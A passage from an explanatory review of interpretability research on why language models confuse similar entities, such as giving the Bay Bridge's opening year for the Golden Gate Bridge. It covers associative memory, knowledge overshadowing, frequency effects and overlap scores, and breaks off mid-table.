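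| Bay Bridge value's push on 1936 at full strength | Push on 1936 when the key is Golden Gate | Lead of 1937 | Probability of 1937, between the two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 8.33 | 5.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.0 | −1.0 | 27% |

With a cosine of 0.6, the neighbour's answer overtakes the right one when the neighbour's fact is more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as strong as the correct fact. This threshold falls to about 1.11 with a cosine of 0.9 and rises to about 3.33 with a cosine of 0.3. One fact might be stronger because it occurred more often in training.

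This kind of error goes in one direction. In the last row of the table, a question about the Bay Bridge would give 1936 a push of 10 and 1937 a push of only 3, so the model would almost always answer correctly. If a model confuses two entities equally often in both directions, unequal storage is a poor explanation.

Several neighbours can also combine to outweigh the right answer. If two other bridges each have a cosine of 0.6 with the Golden Gate Bridge and are linked to the same wrong answer, their contributions add up to 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the right answer if all the links are equally strong. This is more likely for an attribute that many entities share, such as a country or a material, than for an exact year.

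The key can also be slightly wrong. If the text has just mentioned the Bay Bridge, the model might form the Golden Gate key plus a fraction t of the Bay Bridge key. The memory then returns 1 + 0.6t times the Golden Gate value and 0.6 + t times the Bay Bridge value. If the two facts are equally strong, the model outputs the wrong year only when t exceeds 1. If the Bay Bridge fact is 1.3 times as strong, t only has to exceed about 0.31.

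A trained memory need not make any of these errors, however. Meng and colleagues do not assume that the model simply adds up the pairs. They assume the matrix that reproduces all the values with the smallest squared error, W = VK⁺, where K and V contain the keys and values as columns and K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K. If no key is a weighted sum of the others, this matrix returns every value exactly, even when the keys overlap. For the two bridges alone, with G for Golden Gate and B for Bay, it is

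W = [(v_G − 0.6v_B)k_Gᵀ + (v_B − 0.6v_G)k_Bᵀ] / 0.64

Reading the matrix with the Golden Gate key gives (v_G − 0.6v_B + 0.6v_B − 0.36v_G) / 0.64, which is v_G. The matrix already contains a term that cancels the interference, so recall can be perfect even when two keys have a cosine of 0.6.

The correction is limited by the number of dimensions. If there are more keys than dimensions, the keys cannot all be independent of one another, so the memory cannot in general return every value exactly. This is a form of superposition, with entities in place of features.

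Correcting for overlap also makes the memory more sensitive to noise in the key. If two keys have a cosine of c, random noise disturbs the recovered strength of each fact 1/√(1 − c²) times as much as it would if the keys were perpendicular. This factor is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 for 0.99. A model could therefore give both dates correctly in plain questions but mix them up when the surrounding text shifts the key. This would fit the finding of Simhi and colleagues that altered prompts cause errors on facts a model knows, but they did not test this explanation.

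The best evidence for the memory view comes from editing a model's weights. Meng and colleagues calculated a key from a name, searched for a value that would produce a new answer, and inserted the pair into one layer by adding a single product of two vectors to W. This method could make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test of 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The formula accounts for the overlap between keys so that the new fact disturbs the others as little as possible.

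Successfully editing a fact in one layer does not prove that the model originally stored it there. Geva and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and others, who changed facts by editing layers other than those that tracing had identified. It is also unclear how much the keys of real landmarks overlap. Each key has passed through a nonlinear step inside the MLP, so two bridges with similar activations may have less similar keys.

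### Facts not retrieved and facts not selected

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, applied similar methods to wrong answers. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts to three models: Llama-2 (7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J. Llama-2 completed about half of the prompts correctly and the other two about a quarter, which left more than 23,000 errors per model.

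They sorted the errors by applying the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the last token of the name. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved the fact but attention in the upper layers had failed to select it. Otherwise, they concluded that the lower layers had not retrieved enough about the entity.

| Model | Fact not retrieved | Fact retrieved but not selected |
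|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 67.3% | 32.7% |

To check this division, Yu and colleagues added noise to the name and kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the right answer. They then swapped individual outputs between the noisy and original runs. The outputs that mattered most came from lower MLPs at the name for retrieval errors, and from upper attention layers just before the answer for selection errors.

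The two kinds of error also differed in ways that did not depend on how they were sorted. In errors of selection, the name was strongly associated with the right answer (1.17, measured from the model's input vectors) but more strongly with the wrong one (1.69). In errors of retrieval, both associations were weaker, at 0.47 and 0.81. The wrong answer persisted in 86% of the noise samples for errors of retrieval but only 45% for errors of selection. This makes sense if the right answer already scores almost as high as the wrong one when selection fails.

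The researchers also trained the models to strengthen the right answer in MLP outputs and to favour it over the wrong one in attention outputs. After this training, Llama-2 correctly answered 47.6% of rephrased versions of questions it had originally got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. This gain modestly supports their diagnosis.

The 1% threshold is generous, since it covers the top 320 tokens for Llama-2 and about 500 for the other two models. A common city name might rank that high for many entities even if the model hasn't retrieved a specific fact, so the table may overstate selection errors.

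Yu and colleagues studied wrong answers of every kind and did not check whether any were true of a similar entity. Either failure could produce 1936 for the Golden Gate Bridge. If the model does not retrieve 1937, it might guess 1936 as a plausible year. If it retrieves 1937 but fails to select it, it answers 1936 only if something has also made 1936 a candidate. Overlapping keys could do this by returning part of the Bay Bridge value, and so could the words "opened in the year", which make many years more likely.

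### How partial pushes add up to a wrong answer

The part of the prompt that asks for a year matters more than the first studies suggested. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that models rarely rely on a single component to select the right attribute. Several components each raise the logits of many candidates, and the right answer ends up with the highest logit because more of the components raise it.

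They mainly studied a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 handwritten prompts. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the conversion into logits is nearly linear, they could calculate how much each one contributed directly to each possible answer. They also split the contribution of each attention head according to the tokens it had attended to. This revealed four kinds of contribution:

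- Subject heads attend mostly to the name and push attributes of the entity, including ones that the prompt does not ask for. One such head pushes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads attend mostly to the words that specify the request. They push many answers of the right type, such as countries, with almost no regard for the entity.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
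- MLPs at the last token push many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

The runners-up reflect this. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Italy gets a strong push both for being a country and for its connection with the Colosseum, whereas Albania gets one only for being a country and Rome only for the connection.

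For the bridge prompt, the contributions might look like this, in made-up numbers:

| Source | 1937 | 1936 | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| MLPs at the last token | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The subject heads add more to "San Francisco" than to either year, and the relation heads and MLPs slightly favour 1936, but 1937 has the highest total. Suppose the last token attends less to the name, perhaps because the prompt is long, and the subject heads contribute only half as much. The total for 1937 falls to 4.5 and the total for 1936 to 4.7, so the model answers 1936, even though the subject heads still favour 1937, the correct year, and no other component has changed.

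In this example, the preference for 1936 may have nothing to do with the Bay Bridge. Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads and MLPs favour some answers over others, and that these preferences hardly change from one entity to another. Such a component might favour 1936 after any question about an opening year. An explanation of why a model gives the neighbour's year in particular must include at least one push that depends on the name. The 0.6 from the subject heads could be such a push if it came from Bay Bridge facts that the MLPs had returned along with the Golden Gate ones.

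A researcher could tell these possibilities apart by asking the model for the opening years of many bridges. With a fixed preference for 1936, the model would give that year for bridges all over the world, whereas with interference from the Bay Bridge, it would do so mainly for bridges whose representations are similar to the Bay Bridge's.

Extending this account to wrong answers is an inference, because Chughtai and colleagues included only prompts for which the right answer ranked in the top ten, and it usually ranked first. They also chose mostly answers that the first token could identify, such as countries, cities and sports. Years don't always meet that condition, since a model that splits 1937 into "193" and "7" would choose between the two bridges only at the last digit. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the kinds of head are somewhat arbitrary, and they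 did not measure how much each mechanism matters.

### Familiar names and missing facts

A model can also avoid a wrong answer by declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises an entity. They asked Gemma 2 for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to examine the activation at the last token of each name.

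Across all four entity types, some features were active almost exclusively for known entities and others for unknown ones. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a small change to a name could change which feature responded. The top feature for known entities responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the top feature for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

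These features affected how the chat version of the model behaved. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-entity feature instead made the model invent an answer about a basketball player who does not exist. The interventions were large, about twice the length of the activation, so they show more clearly what the features can do than what they do in ordinary use.

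The same features influenced recall. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made later attention heads attend less to the name, even for known entities. In the additive account, this would weaken the subject heads' contribution and make the answer depend more on general preferences.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers traced connections between features in a simplified copy of the model, then tested the main ones by intervening on the original. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For familiar entities, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, which allows the model to reply.

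Asking a model which sport Michael Jordan plays activates features for Jordan. These activate known-entity features, which suppress the model's refusal, and it answers "Basketball". The same question about Michael Batkin doesn't activate the known-entity features, so the model replies that it can't find a record of him. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated these features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

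This mechanism can fail because it may respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and well known in his field, but other people wrote it, so the answer meets the definition of entity confusion. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised Karpathy's name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

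The same thing could happen if someone asks which firm supplied a minor part of the Golden Gate Bridge and the model has never learned the answer. The bridge's name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal, so the model has to name some firm, and one that worked on the Bay Bridge would be a plausible guess. The familiarity of the name explains why the model answers at all, but its choice of firm depends on the mechanisms described earlier.

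It is less relevant to the missing digit in the running example, because there the model is continuing a sentence rather than answering a user, and models without chat training are unlikely to refuse. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with pickleball when given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text. A model that answers 1936 may also have the right date stored, in which case it was not wrong to recognise the bridge.

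Lindsey and colleagues report results that their account does not explain. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and many interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Recognition is one internal signal of a likely error, and Ferrando and colleagues found another in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. This feature distinguished right answers from wrong ones before the model gave them, with a score of 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

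### Which accounts depend on superposition

Under each of these accounts, the error could still occur in a model with ample dimensions, which suggests that none of the accounts depends on superposition. A shortage of dimensions might, however, make the error more likely.

| Account | Why 1936 could occur with ample dimensions | What superposition could add |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping keys | The bridges share properties, and training has not fully corrected for the overlap | With more keys than dimensions, the memory cannot in general return every fact exactly |
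| Fact not retrieved | The model never learned the date, or too little of the name reached its last token | Other stored facts may drown out a weak one |
| Fact not selected | An attention head favours the year with the stronger association | The head may be unable to read one year without part of the other |
| Partial pushes | General preferences outweigh the push from the name | A push for one bridge's attributes may spill over to the other's |
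| Familiar name, missing fact | The model recognises the bridge, does not refuse and guesses | The features for recognition may respond to a name that only resembles a known one |

The associative memory is most closely connected to superposition, because limited space can make the memory's errors unavoidable. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that superposition also matters for selection. They found similar heads reading and writing strongly related features, such as "France" and "Paris", which suggested to them that the model stores these features together in superposition. They left open how a model separates such features when it needs only one.

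The accounts also differ in when the wrong year should first appear. If overlapping keys are responsible, the MLP outputs at the word "Bridge" should already favour 1936 more than they do for an unrelated bridge, before the model has processed "opened in the year". If the request for a year pushes the model toward 1936, that year should gain its advantage only at later tokens. An advantage at "Bridge" would suggest that the error comes from the stored representation of the entity, though not necessarily from a lack of space.

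## When a more familiar association wins

In several of the accounts above, a model answers 1936 because something promotes that year more strongly than the name "Golden Gate Bridge" promotes 1937. Training text could create this imbalance if one association appears in it often and a similar one only rarely. The model might then produce the first association where the second is correct, however its features are arranged.

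### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, for cases in which a question contains several conditions and the model's answer fails to take one of them into account. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what makes this more likely. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model in one of their examples answered with Kim Jong Un, a politician. The answer fits "famous" and "North Korea" but not "singer".

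Their definition compares two sets of statements in the training text. All the statements share some words, and each also has distinctive words. Statements in the larger set end with answer A, and those in the smaller set end with answer B. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt contains the smaller set's distinctive words but the model still answers A, as if it had received only the shared words. For the two bridges, the shared words could be "The … Bridge opened in the year", and the distinctive words "Golden Gate" and "Bay".

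Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with a ratio:

R = p(A | prompt from the smaller set) / p(A | prompt from the larger set)

R is how often the model gives A when A is wrong, divided by how often it gives A when A is right. If R is 0, the model never gives the common answer in the rarer case. If R is 1, the distinctive words don't change how often it answers A.

They found that R depends on three quantities:

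- Relative popularity, P, is the number of statements in the larger set divided by the number in the smaller one.
- Relative length, L, is the length of the shared and distinctive words together, divided by the length of the distinctive words alone.
- Model size, S, is the number of parameters.

R grew in a straight line with the logarithm of each. For popularity, the formula is

R = α log(P/P₀)

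where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Doubling P therefore adds the same amount to R whether the ratio rises from 5:1 to 10:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. The line has to flatten eventually, since a model cannot give an answer more than 100% of the time.

To control these quantities exactly, the researchers trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on sentences of randomly chosen tokens. They varied P from 2:1 to 100:1 and L from 1:1 to 100:1. Random tokens have no meaning, so shared real properties could not have caused the models to mix up the two sets. The data also contained no false statements, which shows that a model can learn to make such errors from entirely consistent text.

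The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts written in ordinary language. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and the question was where the sixth took place. The lines fitted to the random-token models predicted the error rates on these tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%.

Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more anecdotal. When Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo, a model with a public training corpus, for outstanding male nurses, its list included a soccer player and a woman. In this and other examples, OLMo neglected the condition that the corpus mentioned less often. In an error that meets the definition of entity confusion, DeepSeek-V3 attributed the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws.

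Overshadowing fits the running example imperfectly. The Golden Gate Bridge is presumably written about more than the Bay Bridge, so the expected error is to give its year, 1937, for the Bay Bridge. Relative length also favors this error. Counting each word as one token, "Golden Gate" is two of the eight words in its prompt, so L is 4, while "Bay" is one of seven, so L is 7. Overshadowing would produce 1936 after "Golden Gate" only if 1936 were the more common continuation of the shared words, perhaps because several other bridges opened that year.

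Zhang and colleagues suggest that models compress the distinctive words into the shared ones and overgeneralise the popular pattern. They support this with a mathematical bound on a model's error when it applies the popular pattern to new cases. The bound gets tighter as P and L increase, so a model should learn the popular pattern better, but this does not directly show that it should do worse on the rarer one. They studied the models' outputs and left internal representations to future work, so their results neither support nor rule out a role for superposition.

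### Restoring the neglected word

If a model gives too little weight to a word, it may be possible to restore the word's influence while the model answers. Zhang and colleagues built a method for this, CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), which needs no further training.

CoDA first looks for the neglected word. It removes words from the prompt one at a time and compares the probabilities of the next token with and without each word. Candidates that become more probable when a word is missing are ones that the rest of the prompt favours. CoDA combines this evidence with a bonus for candidates that are plausible only when the word is present. Once it has found the neglected word, it gives each candidate y the score

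log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the neglected word)

and chooses the highest. The score measures how much the word raises a candidate's probability.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has to complete "The Bay Bridge opened in the year", for which 1936 is correct.

| Year | Probability with "Bay" | Probability without "Bay" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 45% | 50% | −0.11 |
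| 1936 | 35% | 5% | 1.95 |

Ordinary decoding would choose 1937, the more probable year, but CoDA chooses 1936 because "Bay" makes that year seven times as likely. A very improbable candidate could also score high this way, so CoDA excludes any with less than 1% of the top candidate's probability.

The researchers tested CoDA on three datasets and compared it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The gains that they highlight are the largest on each dataset, in percentage points:

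| Dataset and task | Model | Greedy decoding | CoDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, completing proverbs | Llama-2-7b-chat | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
| NQ-Swap, answering from an altered text | Llama-2-7b-chat | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |
| Overshadow, synthetic statements | Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |

The smallest gain was 5.5 points, for Llama on science questions in MemoTrap. In all three cases in the table, the models still got more than half of the answers wrong, although Llama with CoDA reached 65.0% on the questions about time in Overshadow. CoDA helped less as P and L grew. It did little damage to Llama-2-7B's performance on five general tests of knowledge and reasoning, changing the scores by between −1.8 and +2.2 points.

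In two of the datasets, the right answer is in the prompt and conflicts with something the model has memorized. In MemoTrap, the model has to finish a well-known proverb with an unusual word that the prompt specifies. In NQ-Swap, the prompt includes a passage in which another name has replaced the true answer, and the model has to give the name in the passage. The bridge question differs because the correct and incorrect opening years must both come from memory, so CoDA can help only if the model has stored the correct one.

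### How overshadowing develops during training

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, used a framework they call PhantomCircuit to track overshadowing during training. They also used statements made of random tokens. The statements in each group shared four tokens but had different fifth tokens, and all but one had the same answer. The researchers trained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and tested them after every pass through the data.

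In many of these runs, the models for a time gave the common answer to nearly every exception, then stopped entirely. Huang and colleagues explain this by how much each kind of statement contributes to the loss. Early on, most of the loss comes from the ordinary statements, and a model can reduce it quickly by linking the common answer to the shared tokens. With five ordinary statements for each exception, this shortcut is right five times out of six. Once the model has learned the ordinary statements, the exceptions account for much of the remaining loss, and further training corrects the model's answers to them.

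Larger models began to make the mistake sooner but also recovered sooner. This complicates the claim by Zhang and colleagues that larger models show more overshadowing, because the comparison depends on how long the models have trained. The two results are still hard to reconcile fully, since Zhang and colleagues trained their models until they converged, and Huang and colleagues' models had generally recovered by that stage. Huang and colleagues suggest that commercial-scale models train on so much varied text that training never corrects many of the exceptions, but they did not test this on such a model.

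Models also recovered faster when the ratio of ordinary statements to exceptions was higher. This seems to contradict the log-linear law, but the researchers kept the total size of the dataset fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer exceptions to learn. With six tokens per statement, a dataset of 2.6 million tokens would contain about 72,000 exceptions at a ratio of 5:1 and about 4,300 at 100:1. Recovery was slower with larger datasets, which contained more exceptions.

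As the error rate fell, some attention heads began to give more than 20% of their attention to the fifth token, the only one that distinguishes an exception from the ordinary statements. When the error rate rose, some of these heads disappeared. In one model, the correct answer overtook the common one in layer 5, where one of these heads fed into the next MLP. This fits the earlier evidence that attention heads help select the answer, but something else could have changed both the attention and the error rate.

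Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on invented facts, then removed connections that did little to help it tell an exception from the ordinary case. In the few examples they show, the pruned model changed its preferred answer. They do not report how often this works, and the pruning has to be tuned separately for each prompt.

### Frequency, model size and recall

How often a fact appears in the training text also matters when it has no obvious competitor. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, an index of research publications, to estimate how well the training text covered it. The counts ranged from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas.

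An automated service scored the quality of each of the models' 8,913 references from 0 to 1, based on how well its details matched a real work and how relevant it was to the topic. One of the researchers co-founded the service, so the other four handled the comparison with human reviewers. The service's ratings matched the reviewers' in 94.4% of cases, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

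The main analysis used 16 models of known size from four families. With N for the number of parameters in billions and T for the number of works on the topic, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ T − 5.19)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 100,000 works, the formula predicts a quality of about 0.46. Ten times as many works would raise this to 0.57, and ten times as many parameters to 0.79.

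The formula explains about 60% of the variation between combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.599). Model size alone explains 42%, and topic coverage adds nearly 18 points. It explains more within single model families, 74% to 94%, but each family contributed only three to six models. Of the 38 models, 37 gave better references on well-covered topics.

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with superposition. They suppose that interference from other facts disturbs the reading of each one, and take the typical overlap between random directions, 1/√d in d dimensions, as the level of the noise. They also assume that the signal grows as some power b of the fact's frequency f in the training text. The model recalls the fact when

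fᵇ > 1/√d

More training examples strengthen the signal, and more dimensions reduce the noise. A model with four times as many dimensions would have half the noise, so it could recall facts with a signal half as strong. The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is b log f + ½ log d, where f is frequency and d is the number of dimensions. This is why the formula adds the logarithms of frequency and size.

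This reasoning does not prove that interference causes the errors. Smith and colleagues describe the sigmoid as "motivated by but not derived from the superposition account", and say that their data are consistent with this form but do not rule out others. They could estimate only combinations of their assumed exponents from the fit, so they could not check each assumption separately. Any mechanism that lets larger models store more and makes storage more reliable with repetition could produce a similar curve. The study is also observational and covers only one kind of fact.

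The noise in this account comes from near-random overlap, which is unrelated to meaning, as the earlier calculation showed. It could explain why a model fails to recall a fact, but not why the model gives a similar entity's fact instead. Some errors suggest that models use familiar material when recall fails. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used the surname "Smith" on all 24 topics. But the researchers did not test whether wrong details generally came from related works.

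The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the larger model could recall less famous works. If the same is true of dates, a small model might have trouble recalling when an obscure bridge opened, while a large one should have little trouble recalling when two of the best-known bridges in America opened.

### Known facts and the wrong scientist

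A model can choose the wrong entity even when it can recall the relevant facts. The clearest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who tested models on pairs of similar scientists. Their test, Scientist QA, is part of a larger set called TrapQA. Each of the 2,925 questions in Scientist QA combines a description that fits two scientists with a fact that rules one of them out. To find the pairs, the researchers removed the names from profiles linked to Wikipedia and used a text-embedding model to pick out very similar ones. They then used Google's Gemini to write the questions.

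The researchers tested four models without web search, each at two levels of reasoning. For every question, they also asked two probe questions about the decisive fact, one about each scientist.

| Model and reasoning level | Error rate | Error rate when both probe answers were correct | Share of all errors in which both probe answers were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
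| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

In six of the eight settings, the model made more than half of its errors despite having answered both probe questions correctly. Gemini's shares are high partly because it answered both correctly for about 97% of the questions, and each share is based on fewer than 100 errors. Gemini also helped to write the questions, so its low error rates can't be fairly compared with those of the other models.

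Knowledge still mattered, because in every setting the models had a higher error rate when they got at least one probe question wrong (19% to 41%) than when they got both right. But missing both facts accounted for at most 5.5% of the errors in any setting. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six settings and had an error rate of 3.38% in the worst. The models could therefore compare the two scientists when given the facts, but had more difficulty when they had to recall and apply them in the same step.

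More reasoning greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek but made little difference to GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse with it. Standard hallucination detectors were also of limited use. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, three detectors that use the model's internal activations scored between 0.569 and 0.657, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Models that look facts up can also fail to use them. In *LiveGeo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as agents that chose places and planned journeys in a simulation built from real data on six cities. In some tasks, conditions such as traffic and opening hours changed during the task. Among runs in which the agent had seen every change that mattered, it reported the changes correctly but still made a wrong decision in 36.4% of runs in one setting and 38.6% in another. A wrong decision could be an unworkable route as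 well as a wrong place, so this is only indirect evidence about entity confusion.

### A theorem about shortcuts

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a simplified model of inference. A prompt first brings to mind a "key", which is a salient cue such as a candidate's name, and the key then leads to a "task", such as retrieving a particular relation. Each pair of key and task has a weight, π, equal to its relative frequency in the training text. One pair leads to the right answer, y*, and a competing "shortcut" pair leads to the wrong answer, yₛ. For a prompt z, their theorem states that, approximately,

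P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≥ [π(shortcut pair) / π(correct pair)] × [P(yₛ | z, shortcut pair) / P(y* | z, correct pair)]

The first factor on the right is how many times more frequent the shortcut is. The second compares how reliably each pair leads to its own answer, and the researchers assume that the shortcut is at least as reliable. If the shortcut is also more frequent, the product is greater than 1 and the model prefers the wrong answer.

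In one illustration, a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The training text links Einstein with special relativity so often that the model may choose him despite the "not".

The theorem makes the strong assumption that once the prompt has named the two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative likelihood, and the same applies to the two tasks. That leaves frequency as almost the only thing that can decide the answer, so the assumption nearly guarantees the conclusion. But the prompt includes the decisive fact to make one candidate more likely than the other, and accuracy was above 60% even in the least accurate setting.

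Hu and colleagues present the assumption as a simplification for candidates that rarely appear together in the training text. If a model has often seen the two together, it may have learned which details separate them, and the theorem no longer applies. They also give a looser version in which the prompt can shift the balance only by a limited factor. Suppose the decisive fact makes the right candidate ten times more likely relative to the wrong one. The right candidate still wins by two to one if the shortcut is five times as frequent, but loses by two to one if the shortcut is 20 times as frequent.

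The two San Francisco bridges probably appear together often in text, so the strict version of the theorem would not cover them. On this view, they should be easier for a model to separate than two equally similar bridges that are never compared.

### Fame and particular associations

The simplest frequency-based explanation is that models tend to choose the more famous entity. Hu and colleagues tested this by scoring each scientist's fame by the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions.

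Errors were rarer in those questions, in all eight settings:

| Model and reasoning level | Error rate when the wrong candidate was more famous | Error rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high | 8.20% | 13.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 17.40% | 34.19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 34.69% | 41.25% |

GPT-5.2 at high reasoning also made fewer errors when at least one scientist in the pair was in the top 1% for fame. Its error rate was 5.11% for these pairs and 10.87% for the others. This may be because models have more information about famous people. The decisive fact rules out the wrong candidate, so a model with more information about that candidate should detect the conflict more easily. A pull toward famous names might still exist but be weaker than this benefit.

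Hu and colleagues reply that a model favours an entity because of its associations with particular attributes, such as an institution, an award or a field, and that their theory never depended on overall fame. If a little-known chemist were more strongly linked with a certain prize than a celebrated one, a description that mentions the prize would favour the little-known chemist. The same reasoning could explain why a model gives 1936, the year the Bay Bridge opened, for the more famous Golden Gate Bridge. The training text might mention the Bay Bridge's opening year more often or more consistently, even if the Golden Gate Bridge appears more often overall.

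The reply is plausible but untested. The companies behind these models do not publish their training text, so Hu and colleagues could not count the associations, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that frequency is the only cause of each error. Without such counts, researchers could explain almost any mistake afterwards by proposing a strong association. A model with a public training corpus, such as OLMo, would allow a fairer test. Researchers could count how often each entity appears with each attribute, then predict which pairs the model will confuse, and in which direction, before testing it.

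## Whether overlap predicts real errors

Researchers can also try to predict errors from a model's internal representations. If overlap causes mistakes, the angles between concepts should indicate which questions a model will get wrong before anyone asks them. Lu and colleagues call the search for such questions adversarial concept search. Developers can't write a test for every combination of concepts, so an efficient way to find the risky ones would be useful. The experiments also test whether overlap and errors are correlated in real language models, not only in toy networks.

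### Why noise makes overlap matter

In principle, a model can have overlapping features without making errors. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, provides methods for recovering a long list of numbers from a much shorter one when most numbers in the long list are zero. Suppose features A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from C alone or from a mixture of A and B. If only one feature is active at a time, the activation must come from C, so a suitable decoder can recover the feature perfectly despite the overlap.

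The more two features' directions overlap, the less noise it takes to confuse them. Suppose that exactly one of the two features is active, at full strength, and the decoder picks whichever direction is nearer to the activation. It makes a mistake only if noise moves the activation more than halfway to the other direction. For directions of length 1, this takes noise of at least 0.71 if they are at right angles, 0.45 if their cosine similarity is 0.6, and 0.16 if it is 0.95.

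Lu and colleagues assume that models read their own features imperfectly. In one version of their argument, the model reads each feature by measuring how far the activation extends along a reading direction, and each reading direction differs from the ideal one by at most η. If k features are active, the error in any recovered strength is at most

ε + ηk‖A‖

where ε is the error with ideal reading directions and ‖A‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix that holds the active features' directions. This norm grows as the directions overlap. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine of c, it equals √(1 + |c|), which is 1 at a right angle and never more than 1.41. Overlap between two features therefore raises this part of the limit by at most 41%. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it can't predict how often a real model will fail.

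### A score for compositional interference

To compare questions, Lu and colleagues reduce the overlaps among the n directions that a question involves to one number, the compositional interference (CI):

CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For each direction aᵢ, the sum adds the sizes of its overlaps with all the others. The score is the largest of these sums, divided by n.

Suppose someone asks when the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco opened. With made-up numbers, the cosine similarity is 0.5 between the bridge and the city, 0.1 between the bridge and "opening year", and −0.2 between the city and "opening year".

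| Direction | Sizes of its overlaps | Sum | Sum divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
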